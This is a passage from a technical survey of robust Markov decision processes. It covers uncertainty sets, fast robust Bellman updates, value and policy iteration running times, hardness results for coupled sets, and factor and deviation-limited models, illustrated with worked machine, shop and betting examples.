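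The update takes barely more computation than an ordinary one, but the set can represent very little. If ε is the same everywhere and rewards do not depend on the next state, the term with the minimum is the same for every state-action pair and cannot affect which action is best. The robust policy is then the optimal policy for the nominal model with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − ε). In the machine example, running hard is the better choice at every discount factor, so the planner would not run the machine gently however large ε was. It would prefer gentle running only with a set in which the estimate for hard running is more doubtful.

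### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves as well as how much, so it needs a distance d between states. Its dual is

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p̄(s′) × min over states x of (z(x) + λ × d(s′, x)) − λρ ]

For a given multiplier λ, the probability at each state s′ moves to the state x that minimizes the value of x plus λ times the distance from s′ to x. Checking every pair of states takes up to S² operations for each λ. The dual objective is concave in λ, so bisection works here too.

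Suppose the three outcomes lie on a line in the order 10, 6, 0, one unit apart, and ρ is 0.1. Moving probability from the middle to the worst outcome lowers the mean by 6 per unit of distance. Moving it from the best to the worst lowers the mean by 10 over two units, or 5 per unit. The adversary therefore moves 0.1 from the middle to the worst outcome, which lowers the mean to 6.2. If every pair of outcomes were one unit apart, the Wasserstein and total variation distances would be equal and the worst-case mean would be 5.8.

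Wasserstein balls suit problems whose states have a natural distance between them, such as positions or stock levels, where a slightly wrong model should lead to a nearby state rather than an arbitrary one.

### Transitions that the nominal model rules out

Now suppose there is a fourth outcome worth −50, with probability zero under the nominal model. For the Wasserstein ball, it lies one unit beyond the worst of the original three.

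| Set | Radius | Worst mean | Worst mean with the fourth outcome | Cost per state-action pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 5.80 | 0.20 | S log S |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 5.80 | 0.80 | S log S |
| Chi-square | 0.05 | 5.95 | 5.95 | S, or S log S for a large radius |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.05 | 5.55 | 5.55 | S per bisection step |
| Reversed Kullback-Leibler | 0.05 | 5.50 | 3.90 | S per bisection step |
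| Contamination | 0.1 | 6.12 | 1.12 | S |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 6.20 | 1.80 | up to S² per bisection step |

The radii are in different units, so the sets cannot be ranked by caution from the third column. The Kullback-Leibler ball gives a lower mean than the total variation ball here only because its worst distribution moves 0.128 of the probability, compared with 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.02 would guarantee that at most 0.1 of the probability moves.

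The differences in the fourth column would remain at any radius. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler results do not change, because any distribution that gives probability to the fourth outcome is infinitely far from p̄. *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) writes these distances in a common form, Σ p̄ × φ(p / p̄), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For a state with p̄ = 0, the term becomes p times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. That limit is infinite for Kullback-Leibler and chi-square but finite for total variation and the reversed divergence, so under the latter two the adversary can move probability to the new outcome by using up part of the radius. With the Wasserstein ball, the amount used depends on how far the probability moves. If the fourth outcome were ten units beyond the third, the adversary would do better ignoring it, and the worst mean would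 stay at 6.2.

Whether a set should allow outcomes with zero nominal probability depends on why that probability is zero. In the machine example, the zero chance of breaking under gentle running is only an estimate, but the worst-case value of gentle running would still be exactly 90 with a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball of any radius. A reversed Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 would allow a break probability of up to 0.049, close to the 0.05 assumed in the previous section.

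Other zeros belong to transitions that really are impossible. In an inventory problem, a total variation ball lets a full warehouse empty overnight if an empty warehouse is the worst state. In their 2021 experiments, Ho and colleagues removed such transitions from their L1 sets because allowing them can make policies too cautious. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers who verify software and hardware often go further and require every model in the set to have the same possible transitions. Algorithms for reaching a target state begin by working out which states can reach it, and the answer must not depend on which model the adversary chooses.

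### One budget for all the actions in a state

An s-rectangular set can give the adversary one budget κ to divide among all the actions in a state:

Σ d(p_a, p̄_a) ≤ κ

where the sum runs over actions, p_a is the next-state distribution for action a, and d is any of the distances above. The minimization then no longer separates by action. Until 2018, the usual approach was to pass each update to a general-purpose optimization solver.

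We add to the running example a second action that leads with certainty to the outcome worth 6, and the two actions share a total variation budget of 0.1. By the minimax theorem, the adversary can move first without changing the result. It then minimizes the value of the planner's best action by finding the lowest level u such that it can bring the value of every action to u or below.

For any trial value of u, we can compute the smallest budget that each action requires and add them up. Lowering the first action to 6 takes 0.08 and the second is already at 6, so u = 6 is within the budget. Lowering both to 5.8 takes 0.1 for the first and 0.033 for the second, which exceeds the budget. Bisection converges to u = 5.925, where the first action uses 0.0875 and the second uses 0.0125.

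The planner chooses probabilities that leave the adversary indifferent about where to use its budget. A unit of budget lowers the first action's value by 10 and the second's by 6, so the planner picks the first with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. Each unit then lowers the policy's value by 3.75, whichever action the adversary targets, and the policy guarantees 6.3 − 0.375 = 5.925. If the planner committed to one action, the adversary would use the whole budget on it, and the guaranteed value would be 5.8 for the first action or 5.4 for the second.

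Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann introduced fast updates of this kind for L1 sets at a conference in 2018 and described them in full in their 2021 paper. The homotopy method computes each action's worst-case value for every possible budget. This value is piecewise linear in the budget, so a search over the breakpoints finds the exact answer, and the slopes at that point give the randomized policy.

One test ran 200 rounds of updates with equal weights on an inventory problem with 500 states. When the actions shared a budget, the commercial solver Gurobi took 1,716 seconds and the new method took 20 seconds. When each action had its own budget, Gurobi took 583 seconds and the new method took 0.36 seconds. The speedup was closer to tenfold on a pole-balancing problem, which has only two actions and few possible next states for each.

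### Curved sets and the 2026 framework

The homotopy method relies on straight segments, so it does not work for Kullback-Leibler or chi-square balls. In 2022, Ho and colleagues kept the bisection over u but replaced the traced curves with a projection, which finds the distribution closest to p̄ whose mean is at most u. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the smallest budget that achieves this is

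max over α ≥ 0 of [ −αu − log Σ p̄(s′) × exp(−αz(s′)) ]

The worst distribution is the same tilted one as before, with α in place of 1/λ. For the first action in the example, u = 5.55 requires a budget of about 0.05, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, extended this approach to any convex distance whose costs add up across actions. Anyone who can compute the projection quickly gets a fast robust update. An ordinary round of updates costs AS², where A is the number of actions. Apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy, a robust round costs

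- AS² log S for weighted L1 balls, compared with AS³ log S for the homotopy method
- AS² log A for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and its reverse
- AS³ for weighted L2 balls, which include chi-square balls as a special case (the 2022 paper gives AS² log S for chi-square alone)

The framework excludes s-rectangular sets that tie the actions together in other ways, such as the shop's set with a common q.

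In the 2026 tests, the new method computed a single robust update 10 to 430 times faster than the three commercial solvers for L1 balls, and 4 to 260 times faster for L2 balls. Only one of the solvers, MOSEK, could handle the logarithms in the Kullback-Leibler divergence and its reverse. The new method was 30 to 300 times faster than MOSEK for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 70 to 600 times faster for its reverse.

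The comparison with the older homotopy method is less one-sided. These are times in seconds for a complete run of value iteration with L1 balls:

| Problem | 2026 method | Homotopy method | Gurobi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 10 states and 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 9.35 |
| Random, 50 states and 50 actions | 14.8 | 130.7 | 1,198 |
| Random, 100 states and 100 actions | 103.7 | 4,241 | 32,160 |
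| Inventory, 50 states | 5.10 | 2.56 | 108.6 |
| Taxi, a standard test problem | 560.3 | 31.2 | 10,059 |

The new method was faster on all the random problems except the smallest, but the homotopy method was faster on all 15 standard test problems, by a factor of 18 on the taxi problem. The results probably differ because actions in the standard problems usually lead to only a few next states, while actions in the random ones lead to 30% of all states. The random problems also used equal weights, for which the 2021 paper describes a version of the homotopy method that takes only S log S steps. But with 10 actions, the homotopy method's running time rose about fifteenfold when the number of states doubled from 50 to 100, much more than it should with that version. The test may have used the slower general version, in which case the new method's advantage for equal weights is smaller than the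 results suggest.

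## Robust value iteration, policy iteration and their running time

Even with fast updates, solving a robust MDP is practical only if the algorithm does not need too many of them. The simplest algorithm, robust value iteration, starts from any guess V and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman operator T. The planner doesn't know how far V is from the optimal robust values, so Ho and colleagues base a stopping rule on how much the last round changed V. If a round changes no state's value by more than c, the policy that attains the maxima in that round has a robust value within 2c/(1 − γ) of the best in every state. To get within δ of the best, the planner can therefore stop once the largest change in any state's value falls below (1 − γ)δ/2.

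In the machine example, a planner who accepts a loss of 1 stops when the change falls below 0.05. Starting from zero, the planner needs 50 rounds. Running hard has the higher value in the first round, but running gently, the robust-optimal choice, has the higher value in every later round. The planner therefore has the right policy after two rounds and needs the other 48 only to meet the stopping rule.

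Each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 rounds when γ is 0.9, 688 when it is 0.99 and 6,905 when it is 0.999. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most algorithms for discounted MDPs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

### Policy iteration

Robust policy iteration computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action with the best worst-case value, and repeats until no switch helps. If the machine's planner starts with the policy of running hard, the robust values are 73.5 for a working machine and 66.2 for a broken one. Running gently for one step would raise the working machine's value to 74.9, so the planner switches. The new policy has a robust value of 86.1 and no further switch helps, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations.

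Each evaluation takes more work than in an ordinary MDP, where it requires solving one system of linear equations. Here the adversary has its own control problem, which it can also solve by policy iteration. It starts from any kernel in the set, solves the linear equations for the values, replaces each distribution with the worst one for those values, and repeats until the kernel stops changing. For hard running, the nominal kernel gives a value of 91.7. The adversary then raises the break probability to 0.4, which lowers the value to 73.5, and the kernel does not change after that.

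If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, a single linear program can replace this inner loop, as Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, showed for deterministic policies and sa-rectangular sets. The program looks for the largest values V for which

V(s) ≤ Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) for every p in 𝒫_sa

where a is the policy's action in state s. That is an infinite list of constraints, but linear programming duality reduces it to a finite one of about the same length as the description of the set.

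The same method does not find the best policy. The planner may choose any action, so the constraints need to hold for only one action in each state, and the set of values that satisfy this condition may not be convex.

### Stopping the evaluation early

Evaluating a policy exactly is wasteful when the policy is about to change anyway. For ordinary MDPs, modified policy iteration therefore runs only a few rounds of evaluation before each improvement. Extending this method to robust MDPs is not straightforward. Condon showed in 1993 that several natural schemes that alternate between improving the policy against the current kernel and worsening the kernel against the new policy can cycle forever.

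Kaufman and Schaefer published a version with a convergence proof in 2013. Its improvement step uses the full robust update, and its evaluation step runs a fixed number of rounds of value iteration for the adversary. It applies only to sa-rectangular sets. In 2021, Ho and colleagues introduced partial policy iteration, which also handles s-rectangular sets and lets the planner evaluate policies with any MDP algorithm. The permitted evaluation error in each round must be less than γ times that of the previous round. Early evaluations can be rough, and a policy may be worse than the one before it, but the bound on the error still shrinks at least as fast as γ^k, where k is the number of rounds.

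This guarantee is no better than the one for value iteration, so the case for partial policy iteration rests on measured times. Ho and colleagues ran all three methods at a discount factor of 0.995 with L1 sets and their own fast updates. The times are in seconds:

| Problem | Set | Value iteration | Modified policy iteration | Partial policy iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory, 1,000 states, equal weights | sa | 8.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
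| Inventory, 1,000 states, unequal weights | sa | 393.9 | 14.4 | 6.90 |
| Inventory, 1,000 states, equal weights | s | 217.9 | not applicable | 14.0 |
| Pole balancing, 20,000 states, equal weights | sa | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Pole balancing, 20,000 states, unequal weights | s | 28.5 | not applicable | 9.30 |

The gain is largest in the inventory problem because it has hundreds of actions. An improvement step must find the worst case for all of them, while evaluating a deterministic policy involves only one action per state. Pole balancing has two actions, so the gain is smaller. The comparison with modified policy iteration is less clear, because the test fixed that method's evaluation step at 1,000 rounds and a different number might have been faster.

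First-order methods solve even the individual updates only approximately. Grand-Clément and Kroer's 2021 method takes small gradient steps for both the planner and the adversary toward the solution of each state's max-min problem, updating the values as it goes. Each step takes little computation, which helps when an s-rectangular set has no fast exact update. But the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so high accuracy takes much longer than with a method whose error shrinks geometrically.

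### Exact solutions

All of these methods can approximate the robust value to any desired accuracy. At a discount factor of 0.9, value iteration needs about 22 more rounds for each additional decimal digit. An exact algorithm must return the robust value itself and an optimal policy, even if the values of two actions first differ at the 100th decimal place.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, which includes the digits of the probabilities and rewards. It is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the inputs have, and the numbers it computes have length polynomial in the length of the input.

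Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs if the discount factor is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to turn-based games in 2013. In 2021, Behzadian, Petrik and Ho stated without proof that a polynomial-time bound for L-infinity robust MDPs follows from the result on games.

In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues showed that this claim was an oversight. The 2021 paper dealt with s-rectangular sets, but the only known way to turn a robust MDP into such a game requires an sa-rectangular one. Even for an sa-rectangular MDP, the game needs a separate move for every corner of each uncertainty set, and an L-infinity ball over 20 next states can have 184,756 corners. They then used a different method to prove that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sa-rectangular L-infinity sets at a fixed discount factor.

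In May 2026, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues) extended the result to L1 sets. It also bounded the number of policy improvements for any compact (closed and bounded) sa-rectangular set, assuming an oracle evaluates each policy exactly.

### Why policy iteration finishes

The proof for the planner's loop measures how far each action falls short of the best one when optimal play follows:

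g(s, a) = V*(s) − min over p in 𝒫_sa of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′))

A policy's error is its largest shortfall in any state. This error is at least the largest gap among the actions the policy uses, and at most that gap divided by 1 − γ. In the machine example, running hard has a gap of 86.12 − 84.41 = 1.71. Always running hard has an error of 12.6, which lies between the bounds of 1.71 and 17.1.

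Suppose the current policy is not optimal, and let g be the largest gap among its actions. At a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's error is at most 10g. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the error by at most 0.9, so after 22 rounds it is at most 0.985g. A policy that still used the action with gap g would have an error of at least g, so the algorithm has permanently dropped that action. With 100 states and 10 actions, at most 900 state-action pairs have a positive gap, so the algorithm finishes within about 19,800 rounds. The argument holds for arbitrarily small gaps and for uncertainty sets of any shape.

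The adversary's loop needs a different argument because the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions, and even the corners of that set are too numerous to eliminate one by one. The May paper orders each state's next states from worst to best by their values under the worst kernel. Let F(i) be the probability that the adversary's current distribution gives to the worst i next states, and let F*(i) be the same probability under the worst-case distribution, where F*(i) ≥ F(i). The potential at position i is (F*(i) − F(i)) times the difference in value between next states i and i + 1.

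The largest potential, like the gaps, bounds the remaining error from above and below. Because the error keeps shrinking, the difference F*(i) − F(i) at the position with the largest potential at least halves within a fixed number of rounds. For 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, that number is 73.

The greedy methods for L1 and L-infinity balls leave all but one of the probabilities at the nominal value, a fixed distance from it, or at zero or one, so each difference is a signed sum of on the order of n fixed numbers, where n is the number of states. A counting lemma from the January paper shows that such sums fall into at most about n log n of the intervals between neighboring powers of two. This limits the number of halvings, which could otherwise be infinite. With up to n² combinations of state and position, the loop ends after on the order of n³ log² n rounds at a fixed discount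 factor. Shortly after the January team proved the theorem behind this lemma, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version.

These bounds are far above what happens in practice. In Asadi and colleagues' tests with exact fractions and a discount factor of 0.5, the planner's loop took at most a few dozen rounds on four standard problems with up to 256 states. On a fifth problem, which they designed to be slow, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of states.

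### Where exact solutions become hard

For L_p balls with an integer p above 1, the May paper shows that exact evaluation is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of integers reaches a given integer. Roots appear because the worst case over such a ball involves a norm of the next values. The chi-square formula in the previous section contains a standard deviation for the same reason. Even for square roots, the comparison had no known polynomial-time algorithm when the paper appeared, though researchers had studied it since 1976. Approximate solutions are still possible, and they are enough for a planner that works with estimated probabilities.

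Uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities avoid roots. Suilen and Pérez proved in April 2026 that policy iteration solves the sa-rectangular case in polynomial time at a fixed discount factor, though not in strongly polynomial time, because their evaluation step relies on general linear programming. Zhong and Ye obtained strongly polynomial bounds for interval, weighted L1 and Wasserstein sets in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (October 2026). A strongly polynomial algorithm for every set described by linear inequalities would also give one for linear programming, and whether one exists is a famous open problem.

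Zhong and Ye also found a single linear program whose solutions give the exact robust value and all the optimal stationary policies. The program encodes an entire run of policy iteration as constraints. With 100 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it contains about 29,000 copies of the evaluation problem, so it is of theoretical rather than practical interest.

These results require a fixed discount factor. Linear programming solves an ordinary MDP in polynomial time even when the discount factor is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez showed that an algorithm that did the same for robust MDPs would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is another long-standing open problem. In these games, two players move a token forever around a graph with numbered vertices, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is odd or even.

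### Long-run average reward

Some problems have no natural discount factor, and the planner cares about the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) showed in *Beyond discounted returns* that robust planning then loses some of its useful properties.

The worst model may not exist. In one example, a process waits in a state with reward 0, and the adversary picks the probability α of leaving at each step. At most a fraction 1 − α of the departures lead to a trap with reward −1 at every step, and the rest lead to a trap with reward 0. With α = 0.1 the adversary can lower the average reward to −0.9, and with α = 0.01, to −0.99. With α = 0 the process never leaves, so the average is 0. The adversary can therefore bring the average arbitrarily close to −1 but cannot reach it.

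Raising the discount factor toward 1 can therefore mislead a planner who looks at the worst-case kernel. In the example, the worst α is about 0.09 at a discount factor of 0.99 and tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. At α = 0 the process never leaves the waiting state, which is the best outcome for the planner.

Every compact sa-rectangular set, finite or not, has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and an adversary still gains nothing by changing the kernel over time. For s-rectangular sets, there may be no optimal policy, even if the set is compact and convex. When one exists, it may have to be randomized and change its action probabilities over time. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider this a strong practical argument for sa-rectangular sets, but it must be weighed against those sets' greater pessimism.

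With sa-rectangular sets based on the usual distances, they also show that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and that this policy maximizes the worst-case average reward too. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) bounds how close to 1 the discount factor must be. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead raises the discount factor gradually during value iteration, and proves that the values, multiplied by 1 − γ, converge to the robust average reward. Neither approach guarantees a fast solution, and Grand-Clément and colleagues describe computing an average-optimal policy efficiently as a long-standing open problem in algorithmic game theory.

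## Coupled uncertainty sets and why they are hard

The algorithms in the last two sections need a rectangular uncertainty set, but the errors in a model are often linked across states. For example, a hospital may not know how fast a disease progresses, and that one rate affects the transitions from every stage of the disease. Statistical estimation also leads to coupled sets. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) points out that with enough data, the smallest confidence sets around a maximum likelihood estimate are ellipsoids over the whole kernel, which are not rectangular.

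A planner can always replace a coupled set with its rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee is valid but can be far too pessimistic. Suppose each of 100 states has one possible error, each error lowers the return equally, and the set limits the sum of the squared errors. The hull allows every error to reach its maximum at once, so the worst-case loss is ten times as large as under the original set.

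Sometimes a policy that is optimal for the hull is also optimal for the coupled set. Suppose the shop from the section on rectangular sets has the same chance q of a busy day whatever the previous day was like, which couples its two states. The hull's worst kernel has q = 1/3 in both states, so it also belongs to the coupled set. No policy earns more than 2.67 a day under that kernel, so the rectangular solution is optimal for the coupled set too. The same check works for any convex hull. If the hull's worst kernel lies in the coupled set, the rectangular solution also solves the coupled problem.

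### One unknown in two states

Grand-Clément gives a small example in which the coupling does change the answer. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. An unknown p between 0 and 1 governs both state A and state B. In A, the only sensible action earns 1 − p on average. In B, the planner can take a safe action worth 0 or place a bet that wins 1 with probability p and otherwise loses 1, for an average of 2p − 1. These are the worst-case returns:

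| Start | Always safe in B | Always bet in B | Bet half the time in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The bet is a hedge because its reward is highest when p is high, which is when A's reward is lowest. With a random start, a planner who bets half the time earns 0.25 whatever p is. If the adversary could pick a separate p in each state, the most the planner could guarantee would be 0.

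A planner who is certain to start in B must play safe, and one with an even chance of starting in A must bet half the time. So no single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, even if it can use memory. The best choice in B depends on how likely the process was to start in A, which a Bellman equation cannot take into account. The planner's preferences also change over time, because a planner with an even chance of starting in A wants to bet half the time before learning the starting state, but prefers to play safe after learning that it is B.

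### A convex set in which memory helps

In the two-button example, memory helped because the uncertainty set was not convex. Coupling can make memory valuable even when the set is convex. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between a left and a right state. At each step, it goes to the left state with an unknown probability p, regardless of the current state and action. Before each step, the planner bets on whether the process will stay or move. A bet on staying gives a reward of 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a bet on moving gives 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

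The best stationary policy bets on staying with probability 2/3 in both states and loses 1/3 per step on average, whatever p is. To see that no stationary policy does better, suppose the process starts on the left. If p = 1, it stays there forever, so a policy that loses no more than 1/3 per step must bet on staying with probability at least 2/3 on the left. If p = 0, the process moves right and stays there, so the policy must also bet on staying with probability at least 2/3 on the right. But if p = 1/2, a bet on staying loses 1/2 on average and a bet on moving breaks even, so a policy that bets on staying with probability at least 2/3 in both states loses at least 1/3 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return is −3.33.

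A policy with memory can follow the stationary one for two steps, note where the first step led, and then always bet that the next state will be that one. Its average loss from the third step onward is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, and its guaranteed return is −2.66. To make this learning useless, the adversary would need a kernel with p = 2/3 on the left and p = 1/3 on the right, which is in the rectangular hull but not in the coupled set.

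### Evaluating one policy is NP-hard

With a coupled set, even computing the robust value of a single fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph with n vertices has a route along its edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. It is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

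The graph becomes a robust MDP when each vertex is a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The reward is 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities along the edges, as long as the probabilities of entering each state also sum to 1. This makes the transition matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns all sum to 1. The column condition couples the states, because the more probability one state sends to a vertex, the less the others can send there.

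The adversary wants the process to stay away from the starting state for as long as possible. Let τ be the number of steps until the process first comes back. It begins afresh at each visit, so its return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] × R, which gives

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ])

Under a doubly stochastic kernel, the process spends equal time in all the states it can reach from the start. So the average of τ is the number of those states, which is at most n. Since γ^τ is convex in τ, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of γ^τ is at least γ^n. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ^n).

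If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the process around it. The process then comes back every n steps, and the return is exactly 1/(1 − γ^n).

Conversely, suppose some kernel in the set gives this return. Then τ must always equal n. By Birkhoff's theorem, the kernel is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which sends every state along one edge to a different state. If following a permutation with positive weight from the start led back there in fewer than n steps, the process would also have a positive chance of returning that early, which contradicts τ = n. Every such permutation therefore traces a cycle through all n states.

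With four states and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1/(1 − 0.6561) = 2.91. If the graph consists of two separate pairs of states, the process comes back to its starting state every two steps and the return is 5.26. An algorithm that decides whether the worst return is as low as the threshold would solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Because the MDP has only one policy, that policy's robust value is also the optimal one, so computing the optimal robust value is NP-hard too. Without the column condition, the set would be rectangular and the adversary would face an ordinary MDP.

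Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had published a different proof in 2013, based on integer programming, where the task is to find values of 0 or 1 that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Their proof turns each variable into an uncertain parameter between 0 and 1 and each inequality into a constraint on the uncertainty set. A very large reward penalizes the adversary for choosing fractional values. The proof shows that the robust problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small.

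These results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that handles every coupled set, unless P = NP. They do not show that the problem needs exponential time. Even if P and NP differ, the fastest algorithm might take about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2^n. The results also do not show that every kind of coupled set is hard.

### Factor sets

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied the r-rectangular sets mentioned earlier, in which each row of the kernel is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, or factors:

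P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u_sa(i) × w_i(s′)

where the sum runs over factors i and the weights u_sa(i) are fixed. The adversary chooses each factor w_i independently from its own set 𝒲_i. This independence is essential, because with one factor per state-action pair and arbitrary links between the factors, the formula can describe any uncertainty set.

When rewards do not depend on the next state, the robust Bellman update is

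V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ u_sa(i) × min over w in 𝒲_i of Σ w(s′) × V(s′) ]

The inner minimum is the same for every state and action, so one choice of each factor is the worst for all of them. With 100 states, 10 actions and five factors, a round of value iteration needs five minimizations instead of 1,000. Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that strong duality holds and that value iteration finds a stationary, deterministic optimal policy.

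In their experiments, the factor policy outperformed a policy for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal model. But every stationary policy has the same robust value under a factor set as under that set's rectangular hull. The gain must therefore come from comparing against a rectangular set more pessimistic than the hull, not from the coupling.

If rewards depend on the next state, the worst factor can differ from state to state. The left-right betting example is a factor set with a single factor, and its best policy needs memory. In notes from November 2026, Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy in this setting is NP-hard even with one factor. He found the proof with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

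The proof uses the clique problem, which asks for the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. At each step, the process draws its next vertex from the same unknown distribution, whatever the current vertex. The reward is 0 if an edge joins the two vertices and 1 if not. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a start outside the graph, the return equals the probability that no edge joins two independent draws. If an adversary spreads the probability evenly over a clique of k vertices, this happens only when both draws are the same vertex, which has probability 1/k. Motzkin and Straus proved that no distribution gives a lower return than an even spread over the largest clique, so the worst return is 1 divided by the size of that clique.

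Unless P = NP, this construction also rules out any algorithm that reaches accuracy ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. The values 1/k and 1/(k − 1) differ by more than 1/k², so an accuracy of 1/(2n²) is enough to find the largest clique in a graph with n vertices, and such an algorithm would reach that accuracy in polynomial time. Li and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion from the 2013 result, that no algorithm can reach accuracy ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε) unless P = NP. They suggested that a running time polynomial in 1/ε was the best realistic hope.

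Li and colleagues assume that rewards do not depend on the next state, but the argument covers their setting too. We can make each pair of successive vertices a state and attach the reward to it. This takes about n² states and changes the return only by a constant factor. The rewritten kernel no longer has a single common factor, so the argument doesn't contradict the result of Goyal and Grand-Clement.

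### Limits on the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed another kind of coupling in 2012, in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. The adversary can depart from the nominal kernel at most K times along any trajectory. If the planner can see how many departures are left, the pair (s, j) of the current state and the remaining number serves as a new state:

V(s, j) = max over actions a of the smaller of
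- the nominal update, using the values V(s′, j)
- the worst-case update over 𝒫_sa, using the values V(s′, j − 1)

When no departures are left, only the nominal update applies. The new problem has K + 1 times as many states, but it is rectangular, so dynamic programming solves it.

In the machine example, a departure can raise the break probability from 0.1 to 0.4 under hard running and from 0 to 0.05 under gentle running. The values of a working machine are then

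| Departures left | Value | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.7 | Run hard |
| 1 | 90.0 | Run gently |
| 2 | 89.6 | Run gently |
| Unlimited | 86.1 | Run gently |

With one departure left, the planner runs gently forever and the adversary never uses the departure. Using it would raise the value of the current step to 91.2, because the planner could then safely go back to running hard.

Assuming that the planner can see the departures is strong, because the operator of a real machine sees a breakdown but not whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.4. If the count of departures is hidden and the operator therefore always runs the machine gently, the guarantee against one departure is 89.6 instead of 90.

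Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the idea in 2016 to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once. For any group of unvisited states, the adversary's choices so far determine which kernels remain possible. A set is k-rectangular if this remaining set always has at most k different versions. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a limit of K departures gives k = K + 1. The enlarged problem has at most k times as many states, but k can be very large, and the planner must still observe the transition probabilities the adversary has chosen. Grand-Clément notes that it is unclear how to extend the general model to an infinite horizon.

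### Uncertain rewards with a known kernel

Coupled uncertainty sets are much easier to handle when only the rewards are uncertain. With a known kernel, the return is Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a), where d is the occupancy measure. The worst-case return over any set of rewards is a minimum of linear functions of d, so it is concave in d. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, so maximizing the worst-case return is a convex optimization problem. Any history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary one, so memory doesn't help as long as the planner never observes the rewards.

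*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot et al., 2024) studies reward functions that lie in a single L_p ball. For an L2 ball of radius β, the worst-case return is the nominal return minus β times the L2 norm of d, the policy's visit frequencies over state-action pairs. This penalizes policies that concentrate their visits on a few pairs.

Suppose the errors in the machine's three rewards have an L2 norm of at most 1. The guaranteed return is then 82.5 for always running hard and 80 for always running gently. Running hard with probability 0.58 raises the guarantee to 84.2, because the adversary must divide its budget between the two actions. If instead each reward could be wrong by up to 1 independently, every policy would lose exactly 10 in the worst case, and the best guarantee would be 81.7.

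This convexity depends on the kernel being known. Grand-Clément proves that if both the kernel and the rewards are uncertain, and rewards depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even when both uncertainty sets are convex and s-rectangular.

### One ball around the whole kernel

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study a single L_p ball of radius β around the whole kernel. They assume β is small enough that no probability becomes negative. This assumption rules out nominal models with impossible transitions, such as the one for the machine.

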